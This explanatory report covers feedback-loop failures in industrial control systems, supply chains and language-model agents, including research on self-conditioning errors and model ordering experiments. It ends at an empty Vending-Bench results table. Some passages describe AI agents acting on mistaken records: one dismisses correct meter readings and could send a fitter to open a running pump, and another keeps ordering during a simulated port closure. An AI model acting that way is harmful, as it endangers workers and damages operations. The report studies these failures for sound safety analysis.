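# Feedback-loop failures in autonomous industrial systems

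## What is an industrial agent, and what does it mean for one to fail through feedback?

An *industrial agent* is software that reads the state of a physical or logistical operation, chooses actions and carries them out with little or no human approval. Industrial plants have used automatic control for generations. The simplest example is a thermostat, which switches a heater on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. In recent years plant owners have begun to hand some of this work to software that learns how to run a process, or that draws on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. An agent's actions change the data on which its next actions depend, creating a *feedback loop*. The loop usually keeps a process steady, but sometimes it makes a small error grow into a shutdown, spoiled product or an injury.

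A heat exchanger that cools oil shows the parts of a feedback loop. Hot oil runs through a bundle of metal tubes, cold water runs around them, and heat passes through the tube walls into the water. A thermometer where the oil leaves is the *sensor*. A motorised valve on the water pipe is the *actuator*, the device that changes something physical. The operators want the oil to leave at 60 °C, which is the *setpoint*. An agent controls the valve. It reads 64 °C, compares that with 60 and opens the valve a little. More water flows, the oil cools, and a minute later the thermometer reads 61. The agent opens the valve slightly further, and it keeps measuring and adjusting for as long as the plant runs.

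Engineers call this a control loop. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. It distinguishes three ways of running a control system. In open loop, fixed settings govern the output. In closed loop, the output affects the input in a way that keeps the process on target. In manual mode, people do everything. The exchanger is a closed loop with or without an agent. Many plants would control the valve with a PID controller, a short formula that computes each move from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer can work out in advance what that formula will do, but an agent's choices are harder to predict because they come from a trained model.

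### Where agents sit in a plant

A large plant contains many such loops. Engineers commonly sort the equipment around them using the Purdue model, whose levels run from the pipework at 0 to head office at 5. The table's right-hand column follows joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber-security agencies.

| Level | What sits there | At the heat exchanger | Typical use of AI |
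|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, water valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and similar devices | The controller that moves the valve | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory systems | Distributed control systems (DCS), operators' screens | The display where an operator types in the setpoint | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
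| 3: site-wide systems | Production management software, archives of process data | Years of temperature records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business systems | Corporate IT | Oil orders, water bills | LLMs and agents for workflow and analysis |

The values an agent is allowed to change matter more for safety than the level it runs at, because the levels are connected. NIST describes control loops as often nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another and cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A Level 3 program that is allowed to change the exchanger's setpoint therefore controls the water valve, even though it never sends the valve a command.

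One of the longest-running agents that move valves without approval does not use a language model. At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not been able to do this. The automation company Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and used it to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), the model has run the valves for more than four years, and in its first year it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa sponsored that article and the figures come from its customer, so both firms had reason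 to present the project as a success. Yokogawa (2025) also reports that several agents of the same type directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

Language-model agents, in which an LLM makes the choices and calls software tools, mostly operate further from the physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC say LLMs typically sit at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes working on data exported from the plant. Control-system vendors are bringing agents into the control room. Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants, which diagnose stalled start-ups or rank alarms and act only with human approval. Honeywell's Experion Cognition platform normally runs on Level 3 hardware, separate from the conventional control system. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that a small language model turns written procedures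 into automated instructions ahead of time, and that plant experts verify every one before operators can use it. The language model writes nothing new while the plant is running, but the platform may still take some actions by itself, such as replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value.

Honeywell's managers differ in how far they think this has gone. Jim Masso, who heads its process automation business, said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", according to *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*, a Hydrocarbon Engineering report on a live proof of concept in Abu Dhabi. Colin Hams, who previewed the platform to users, said process control was in "the very early adoption stages" of AI. Hams's description fits the rest of the evidence better. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents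 that run on language models, finds that industrial applications are still at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows. James Alan Miller of TechTarget likewise thinks today's industrial agents do more coordination than control, such as routing work orders, checking stock and suggesting which technician to send.

Adoption figures are rough. In Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, 42% reported using machine learning, 40% generative or agentic AI, and 18% physical AI or closed-loop systems. The categories are broad (a chatbot in the purchasing office would count towards the 40%), and the figures don't show how many of these systems act without approval. Only about one use case in five had spread consistently across sites.

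Researchers are testing language models much nearer to the equipment. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, gave each feedback loop in a dairy-barn ventilation case its own LLM operator, which acted every five minutes. In one version, a fixed chain of rules settled conflicts between the operators. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses a small language model to recommend settings for PID controllers, though the paper cautions that its benchmark "does not establish plant readiness". Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, would let an LLM propose how to recover from a fault only if an outside program checks each proposal. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial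 process control*, calls direct deployment in safety-critical settings unacceptable because the models give varying answers, invent facts and lack an inherent understanding of physics.

Agents, then, have no general permission to act without approval at any level of the plant. At Levels 1 and 2, a few reinforcement-learning agents move valves on particular units, within fixed limits. Around Levels 2 and 3, commercial agents mostly recommend actions, and where they act alone they use responses that engineers have vetted. Language-model agents in business systems have more room to finish bounded tasks by themselves, because an error such as a misrouted work order does not physically damage the plant. But these systems also have feedback loops, since an agent that reorders stock changes the inventory records it will use to calculate its next order.

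### Four degrees of autonomy

The harm a bad decision can do depends heavily on who must approve it before it takes effect. An agent that *advises* proposes an action and leaves a person to carry it out. Strictly, such software does not meet the definition of an industrial agent, but plants tend to start with it. In an example from the IEEE Computer Society, an agent recommends servicing a machine by number of cycles rather than by calendar, and an operator reviews the evidence and decides. The ENEOS column ran this way for six months, with operators reviewing the model's valve settings and typing the ones they accepted into the control system by hand.

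An agent that *acts after approval* carries out the action itself once a person has agreed, as Emerson's agents do. This small change from advising can matter, because an operator has to read a valve setting to type it in but can click "accept" without reading it.

An agent *acts under watch* when it needs no approval but a person follows what it does and can step in before harm occurs. In January and February 2022, the ENEOS model controlled the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, however, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

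An agent *acts unwatched* when nobody follows it closely enough to step in. A plant can drift into this without anyone choosing it. The ENEOS staff told Yokogawa that operators now feel comfortable leaving the column to the model, and they can still switch it off. This counts as watching only if someone would notice trouble in time to use the switch.

In this report, operation is *supervised* if a person watches the agent or approves its actions and can intervene in time, and *unsupervised* otherwise. The same words have an unrelated meaning in machine learning, where they describe whether training examples have labels.

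An agent's authority is also separate from its ability. Ren and colleagues grade industrial agents on five levels of capability, from looking up documents to improving their own strategies. Even at the third level, where an agent can plan a whole repair, they expect people to confirm safety-critical steps. A crude agent may have full control of a cooling system while a very capable one is allowed only to advise.

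### Failing through feedback

Suppose a new batch of oil reaches the heat exchanger with more wax than any batch in the agent's training data. Wax settles on the cold tube walls and insulates them, so less heat leaves the oil and the thermometer reading climbs to 63 °C. In the training data, a high reading always meant too little water, so the agent opens the valve. The reading dips, which looks like success, but the tube walls are now colder, so more wax settles and the reading climbs again. The agent then opens the valve further, repeating a response that would have been correct with ordinary oil.

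This story starts with a case of *brittleness*, a sudden loss of performance when conditions pass the limits that a system's builders designed or trained it for. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every system performs well only within a limited envelope, because its resources are finite and its surroundings vary. At the edge of the envelope, the system's behaviour changes in kind, much as a material under stress can crack instead of bending. A good record inside the envelope is weak evidence about what happens beyond it. The ENEOS model coped with seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and with daily changes in feedstock, which suggests a wide envelope but does not show where it ends.

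The *feedback-loop failure* begins after the first valve move. The agent's actions produce data that lead it to take more of the same action, and the harm builds with each round. When the actions enlarge the deviation, as with the wax, the loop is a *reinforcing loop*, and how fast it grows depends on the size of each correction and on delays in the process. Without feedback, a brittle agent that meets a surprise may spoil one batch, but feedback can turn the same surprise into a blocked exchanger.

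A single wrong output differs from a failure through feedback because the loop corrects it. If the agent once opens the valve twice as far as it should, the oil comes out at 52 °C, the thermometer shows it, and the agent closes the valve again. In a component breakdown, a part stops working. For example, the valve stem snaps and the agent's commands no longer have any effect. In a cyberattack, a person chooses the false readings or commands and can keep adapting them.

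Each of these can set off a feedback-loop failure, in which case both labels apply. If a thermometer sticks at 63 °C, the thermometer is broken, but the agent causes the flood of cold water that follows by adjusting the valve again and again in response to a reading that never changes. Replacing the thermometer would not fix the lack of a safeguard to stop the agent before its fortieth adjustment. Stuck sensors are also easy to miss, since a stuck or drifting value can stay within its permitted range and never trigger an alarm. Control Global reports that Honeywell built one of its agents to look for such values. Automatically replacing the bad reading should prevent some failures, but if the calculated substitute is wrong, every controller that uses it will act on an error that the software introduced.

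Feedback-loop failures share three conditions. The agent has a wrong picture of the process, whether from a bad sensor, stale data or a situation outside its training. It has the authority to act on that picture repeatedly. And no independent check stops the repetition. If any one of these were absent, the exchanger would probably survive. A pressure gauge across the tubes would reveal the blockage to an agent that took the reading into account. An operator who had to approve each move might refuse the fifth. An *interlock*, a fixed rule outside the agent that blocks an action or forces the process into a safe state once a reading crosses a limit, could hold the valve where it is. At ENEOS, rule-based limits constrained the model, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed on. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said "the AI model was never the only safety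 barrier". The check must actually be independent, because an interlock that takes its temperature from the same frozen thermometer will also read 63 °C and won't trigger.

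## How does a small error grow into a runaway?

Most errors in a control loop die out because the controller detects them at the next reading and corrects them with its next action. An error grows when something in the loop disrupts this correction. For example, the readings may be out of date, or the corrections may worsen the problem they are meant to fix. Both can happen when every part is working, and in the simplest case the only cause is a delay.

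### Correcting on old readings

Suppose the oil in the heat exchanger has been leaving at 70 °C for several minutes, 10 °C above the setpoint. Once a minute, the agent adjusts the water valve to cool the oil by 0.8 °C for every degree of deviation on the thermometer. If the reading is current, the first adjustment lowers the oil temperature by 8 °C and the second by 1.6 °C. The remaining error of 0.4 °C is too small to matter.

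If the readings arrive two minutes late, the first adjustment still takes off 8 °C. But the next two readings date from before that adjustment, so they also show 70 °C, and the agent takes off another 8 °C each time. The oil, which needed to lose 10 °C, has now lost 24 °C and is at 46 °C. The agent won't get a reading below 60 °C for another two minutes. When the low readings arrive, it overcorrects in the other direction in the same way.

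A short equation describes this behaviour:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here x(t) is the deviation from the setpoint at step t, and d is the age of the reading in steps. The *gain*, k, is how large a correction the agent makes for a given deviation. The deviation dies away only if k is above zero and below 2·sin(π/(2(2d+1))). In *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, Matsunaga gives the same limit in cosine form and credits it to Kuruklis and to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976). The table shows the limit for short delays and the result at each delay for a gain of 0.8 and a starting deviation of 10.

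| Delay d (steps) | Limit on k | Deviation over the next eight steps when k = 0.8 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2, 0.4, 0.1, then practically 0 | Dies away at once |
| 1 | 1 | 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8, 3.3, 5.5, 2.9, −1.5 | Swings, then dies away |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9, 21.5 | Swings wider and wider |

In the bottom row the oil falls to 44.4 °C and then climbs to 81.5 °C, which is worse than the original problem. The next low point is 32 °C below the setpoint. In a real exchanger the swings would continue, but they would stop growing once the valve was travelling all the way from shut to fully open.

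A smaller correction prevents the runaway. With a gain of 0.3 and the same two-minute delay, the oil never gets more than 2.6 °C too cold, and after nine minutes it stays within 1 °C of the setpoint. But a lower gain also slows the response to real disturbances, so whoever tunes the loop has a reason to set the gain as high as the delay allows. That limit is only 0.15 at a delay of ten steps, and doubling the delay from there roughly halves it.

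A trained agent can learn a gain that suits the delay in its training data and then meet a longer delay in operation. A congested network or a dirty sensor pocket could add the extra minute that moves the exchanger from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, even if the agent has not changed. An engineer has to test a trained model to find out its gain. Human approval can also add to d, for example if an operator needs two minutes to accept each valve move and the agent keeps proposing moves from readings taken before the last one took effect.

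### Corrections that cause the deviation

When readings arrive late, the agent applies the right remedy for too long, and the deviation tends to swing back and forth. In a reinforcing loop, such as the one the waxy oil set off in the exchanger, the remedy itself is wrong, and the deviation tends to drift in one direction.

Let g be the fraction of a deviation that returns after one pass around the loop. If the first film of wax raises the reading by 3 °C, and the agent's response deposits enough new wax to raise it by another 1.5 °C, then g is 0.5. The response to that 1.5 °C adds 0.75 °C, and so on. The total is the first error multiplied by 1 + g + g² + g³ + …, which equals 1/(1−g) when g is below 1. With g at 0.5 the reading ends up 6 °C too high, and with g at 0.9 it ends up 30 °C too high. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the reading climbs until the valve is fully open or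 the tubes block.

The multiplier rises steeply as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20. A plant could therefore run for years with g at 0.9, with every disturbance eventually settling, and then lose control after a modest change such as colder river water in winter.

The speed of a runaway depends on how long each pass takes. At g = 1.1, the additions double in size about every seven passes. For a valve that moves once a minute, that is about seven minutes, which leaves some time to notice the problem. When passes take seconds, there is almost no time, as in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, where high voltage disconnected generators and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

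### Ordering loops in supply chains

An agent that orders stock also runs a control loop. The stock level takes the place of the oil temperature, orders take the place of valve moves, and the delivery time is the delay. In a supply chain, one company's orders are also the next company's demand. Small changes in what customers buy tend to become larger changes in orders at each stage back towards the factory. This is called the *bullwhip effect*.

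Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large the effect must be for one common ordering rule. A shop forecasts daily demand as the average of the last p days. Each day it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to the forecast for a lead time of L days. If demand on one day is independent of demand on the next, the variance of the shop's orders is at least

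1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of its customers' demand. With a lead time of two days and a five-day average, that is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12.

A single busy day shows where the extra variance comes from. Customers usually buy 100 crates a day, and one day they buy 110. The shop orders 114, which is 110 to replace what it sold and 4 more because its forecast, a five-day average, has risen by 2 crates and it wants two days' worth of forecast demand in hand or on the way. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, and the shop orders only 96. The supplier therefore sees orders rise by 14 and later dip by 4 after a single 10-crate rise in customers' purchases.

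In general, each order is 1 + L/p times the latest demand, minus L/p times the demand p days before. Here those weights are 1.4 and 0.4, and their squares, 1.96 and 0.16, add up to 2.12. This sum is a lower bound because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock to recent ups and downs will vary its orders further. Michna (2014) later derived the formula as an equality in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*. If three stages in a row follow the rule, each forecasting from the orders it receives, the bounds multiply to about 9.5.

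The shop in this example has made no mistake, but people often place new orders without fully counting the goods already on order. If a manager orders a fraction k of the shortage every day and ignores what is on its way, the shortage follows exactly the delay equation above. With four days between order and delivery, its swings keep growing once k exceeds about 0.35. Subtracting the goods on order from each new order removes the delay from the calculation, because the manager then counts each order as soon as it is placed.

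Researchers study this habit with the Beer Game, a simulation in which four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory and try to keep the supply chain's total cost down. In John Sterman's 1989 experiment, players accounted for only about a third of the goods they had on order. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) is one of several recent studies that use language models as the players.

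*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which several models each played the same 25-week game 30 times with identical customer demand. The better models had lower average costs than student teams, by 33% for GPT-5 mini and 77% for Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. But costs varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of total cost was 26% of the mean for Qwen-3 4B, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick, and GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average.

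With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's order in a given week was nearly the same in every run, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The spread at each stage also widened over the weeks, because an odd order in week 3 changes the agent's stock in week 6. Long and colleagues call this *agent bullwhip*. They tried to remove it by sampling each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but the runs stayed about as far apart as before. This method should have worked if the models had a sound policy with some random noise on top, so the researchers conclude that the models had no stable ordering policy.

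Those models are now more than a year old. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four newer ones in a similar chain. An importer replaced the distributor, and a port sat between the importer and an overseas factory. In normal weather, none of the four produced a bullwhip on average, because their orders varied less than consumer demand at every stage. A formula fitted to Sterman's human players produced factory orders with 3.76 times the variance of demand.

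This result is less reassuring than it looks because Joo and colleagues told every agent how consumer demand was distributed. No agent had to forecast demand, and forecasting is the source of the variance in Chen and colleagues' formula. Under these conditions, a simple fixed rule that restores stock to a set target also passed demand on almost unchanged, and it cost less than any of the language models.

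The agents had more trouble once a typhoon warning arrived. On day 11 of the simulation, all four companies learned that the port had a 50% chance of closing. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. If the port closed, it would stay closed from day 17 to day 19, and the importer would lose about 12 units of supply. Goods took four days to arrive, so only orders that the importer placed on day 11 or 12 could arrive before a closure. As a benchmark, Joo and colleagues used a chain in which only the importer raised its target stock, by 12 units times the stated probability of closure.

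The table compares the four models with that benchmark. The first column of figures covers runs where the update raised the probability to 70%. The costs are averages over all outcomes. In this simulation, the fixed rule costs about 593 per run in normal weather.

| Model | Extra orders under the warning, relative to the benchmark | Share of goods on order that the agents counted | Cost that the warning added |
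|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | 69–90% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | 47–80% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | 52–84% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | 27% at most | 169 |

The warning raised average costs for every model, although for Terra and Sol the increase was too small to distinguish from chance over ten demand sequences. Costs rose most for Sonnet, even though Opus ordered more extra stock. When the 70% warning came true, Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering from the importer before and during the port closure, which drained the stock of the only company the closure had cut off. The importer's backlog tripled. From day 16 to day 19, the Sonnet agents together ordered about 31 units more than they did in the same closure without a warning, while agents running on the other three models cut their orders.

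Sonnet's agents also took the least account of goods on order. At the retailer and the factory, they even ordered slightly more when more was on its way. In normal conditions this did little harm, perhaps because they made up less than a tenth of any shortage per day, well below the limit of 0.35. Four models are too few to show that neglecting goods on order caused the loss, as Joo and colleagues acknowledge, and all four ran with low reasoning effort and a single prompt. Still, the experiment shows that an ordering agent can look stable in normal conditions and behave quite differently after one piece of alarming news.

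### Overload that outlasts its cause

In the loops so far, an error grows because the agent keeps responding to it. A system can also stay in a bad state after the disturbance that caused it has passed. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) names this pattern and describes it in general terms, drawing on years of experience running large computer systems. In a *metastable failure*, a trigger such as a burst of traffic overloads a system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

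Programs often react to a late answer by sending the request again. This is sensible if the first request got lost, but if the server is merely slow, the second copy adds to its work and makes it slower. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a small example at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In the simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its queue holds up to 150 requests. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times.

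In the simulation, traffic rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. The queue grows by about 5 requests every second. After ten seconds it holds 50, so a new request waits five seconds, which is the client's time limit. Clients then time out and retry, which adds traffic, and the queue soon fills. A new request then has 150 ahead of it and waits 15 seconds, three times the limit.

Then traffic drops back to 5 new requests a second, half the server's capacity of 10. Each new request times out and its sender retries up to five times, so as many as 30 requests a second can arrive. The queue stays full, although without the retries it should empty in about half a minute. The server works at full speed, but most of its answers arrive after the sender has stopped waiting. It had not recovered when the simulation ended 30 minutes later. Isaacs and colleagues reproduced the failure with an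 emulated service on real cloud infrastructure.

The same server recovers from the same surge if its queue limit is 35 instead of 150. A request that joins the end of a full queue then waits three and a half seconds, which is within the client's time limit, so the server's work is useful again. The longer queue turns fewer requests away, but it makes the failure possible.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for when a system is safe, meaning that it will always recover once the trigger has gone. Its load must be below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which its reactions can multiply the work or shrink the capacity. Two retries can at most triple the work, so a server that handles 300 requests a second is safe below 100. With no limit on retries, no load is safe. In the example from Isaacs and colleagues, five retries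 can multiply the work by six, which puts the safe load at about 1.7 requests a second. The server's usual load of 5 looked comfortable but was well above that. Failure is possible above the safe load but not certain, as the shorter queue shows.

Companies run above the safe level on purpose because spare capacity costs money. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, which stores recent answers for fast access. The cache handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

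Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 cases that fitted the pattern, though some were only plausible matches. They added one more from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations, and retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported ones. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable, and part of the AWS outage of October 2025 followed a similar course. Companies only publish reports on serious incidents, so these figures show how severe such failures can be but are a poor guide to how often they happen.

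Removing the trigger doesn't end a metastable failure, which is why these outages last so long. Engineers who find a faulty update and reverse it may see no improvement. In more than half of the published cases, they had to cut the load. The necessary cut can be small. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. After a 200-second surge, its queue was still full ten minutes later, but throttling the traffic to 8 requests a second let it recover quickly. Without retries, the model has no stuck state, and a full queue drains on its own.

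Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom and that the underlying fault is two components each restoring their own stability in a way that upsets the other. For example, a client resends its request to get an answer while the server works through its queue in order, and together they keep the queue full. Serving original requests before retries can fix this without slowing retries or reducing traffic. On this account, a metastable failure need not look like overload. In one such failure at a large gaming company, the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

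In plants, several controllers and agents often act on the same equipment, and their interactions can turn a small error into a runaway. Suppose a dispatch agent in a warehouse sends a second vehicle whenever a pallet is late. A blocked aisle delays a few pallets, the extra vehicles crowd the neighbouring aisles, more pallets run late, and the jam remains after someone has cleared the first aisle. The dispatcher and the vehicles' collision avoidance would both be working as designed. The documented cases come from computing services, however, so it is unclear how often this happens with physical equipment.

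### Learning from one's own effects

The slowest of these loops runs through an agent's training data. Many companies retrain their models regularly to keep up with changing conditions. If people or machines have acted on a model's earlier predictions, the new data contain the results of those actions, and the next model learns from them.

Suppose a plant uses a model to predict pump failures. The plant has 100 strongly vibrating pumps, 40 of which would break down within a year without repairs. The model learned this pattern from old records, so it orders repairs for all 100. The repairs work, and only 4 pumps fail. The company then retrains the model on that year's records, which show 100 pumps with strong vibration and 4 failures. If 5% of quiet pumps fail, vibration now looks like a sign of good health. The new model orders no repairs for vibrating pumps, and 40 of them break down the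 following year. After another round of retraining, the model orders the repairs again.

The plant ends up alternating between good years and bad ones. As with the late thermometer readings, each correction responds to a situation that the previous correction has already changed, but here each step lasts a year. Keeping the old records only postpones the problem. If the company adds each year's data to the original set and repairs pumps whose predicted risk is above 20%, the estimate falls from 40% to 22% after one year of successful repairs. After two years it falls to 16%, which is below the threshold, so the repairs stop.

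*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem for risk scores in general. Actions based on a score change the outcomes it predicts, so its measured accuracy falls, most of all when the actions succeed. This makes the error hard to spot from performance figures. A maintenance manager who sees that 96 out of 100 warnings were not followed by a failure may conclude that the model raises too many false alarms, when in fact the crew prevented most of the predicted failures.

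Recording which pumps received repairs helps only if some similar pumps went unrepaired. In the example, the crew repaired every vibrating pump, so the records do not show what happens when vibration is left alone. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in real maintenance records, where the existing policy determined how much care each machine received. Assigning maintenance at random would solve this problem but is hard to do with working machines. The paper instead uses statistical methods to estimate how each machine would have fared under a different amount of maintenance. These methods still need some variation in past maintenance.

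The 2020 analysis suggests more complex modelling, controlled interventions or a *hold-out set*, a group of cases on which nobody acts on the score. If the plant left 10 of its 100 vibrating pumps alone, about 4 of them would fail, and the data for the next model would show that vibration is still dangerous. The drawback is three or four breakdowns a year that the crew could have prevented. A plant might accept that for cheap pumps with spares available, but probably not for equipment whose failure could injure someone.

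## What loops do language-model agents fall into?

The loops described so far run through equipment, stock or training data. An agent built on a language model also has a loop that runs through text, because it works from a written record of its own activity and everything it does adds to that record. Once the record contains a mistake, the agent may keep acting on that mistake even if nothing in the plant or warehouse has changed.

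### The agent cycle

The text that a language model receives is its *context*. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has nothing else to go on. Suppose an agent plans maintenance at a pumping station. An ordinary program runs the agent by repeating four steps:

1. The program sends the model the context, which contains its instructions, a list of tools and everything that has happened so far.
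2. The model replies with text that names a tool and how to use it, for example to read the flow meter on pump 12.
3. The program runs the tool and receives a result, such as 40 litres a second.
4. The program adds the model's reply and the result to the end of the context, then goes back to step 1.

Suppose the agent misreads a work order and writes in its context that pump 12 is out of service, when the fitters have stopped pump 21. The flow meter on pump 12 shows 40 litres a second. That reading is correct and should expose the mistake. But because the agent believes the pump is stopped, it decides the meter is probably broken and orders a new one. The power meter then shows pump 12 drawing current. Having already recorded one faulty meter, the agent treats this second correct reading as evidence of a bigger problem, perhaps a fault in the data network.

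In the waxy heat exchanger, the agent's actions physically made the next reading worse. Here the meters are always right and pump 12 never changes. The danger comes when the agent acts on its record, such as by sending a fitter to open a pump that is still running.

### One error in a hundred steps

People often estimate an agent's reliability by multiplying. If each step goes right 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps all go right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the sum around. If p is the accuracy of a single step, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after about

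H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance (s = 0.5), H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain that looks tiny on a single step therefore makes the agent usable for tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration. An agent that catches most of its errors will do better than the formula predicts, at least on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

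When one error makes others more likely, a calculation that assumes errors are independent can correctly predict how often an agent fails but greatly underestimate the number of errors in each failed run. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% of steps afterward (both figures are invented). Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But an average failed run contains nearly seven errors, compared with one or two if the rate stayed at 1%. The additional errors would be expensive if each were a wrong order to a supplier.

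### Models that repeat their own mistakes

To test whether errors lead to more errors, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors are not counted again.

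The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns was therefore falling as the task went on.

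Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

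Making the models bigger solved the problem of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained planted errors. This may be because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a long column of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

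Models that reason at length before answering did not show self-conditioning. On turn 100, Qwen3 models in this mode were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right, and their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Such reasoning has since become standard in leading models, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in the agents that companies install today. Ignoring earlier answers is harder in a plant, though, because an agent may have only its own record to check whether it has already opened a valve, whereas the adding task supplies all the inputs again in the context.

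The other remedies had drawbacks. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total on every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. This method suits a running total, which needs only the last answer. In a maintenance record, it could erase the only line that explains why a pump is off.

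The researchers also examined a published collection of failed agent runs on tasks more realistic than adding numbers. They reviewed the runs by hand and judged that errors resembling self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Deciding what counts as a repeated mistake is partly subjective.

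### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a much longer job. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine for the company Andon Labs, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It found suppliers by web search, ordered by email and set prices. It also directed a second agent, which stocked the machine and collected cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The main agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, but it could save notes.

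The table shows some of the results. For comparison, one person who played for five hours finished with $844.

| Model | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped | Average day on which the memory filled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
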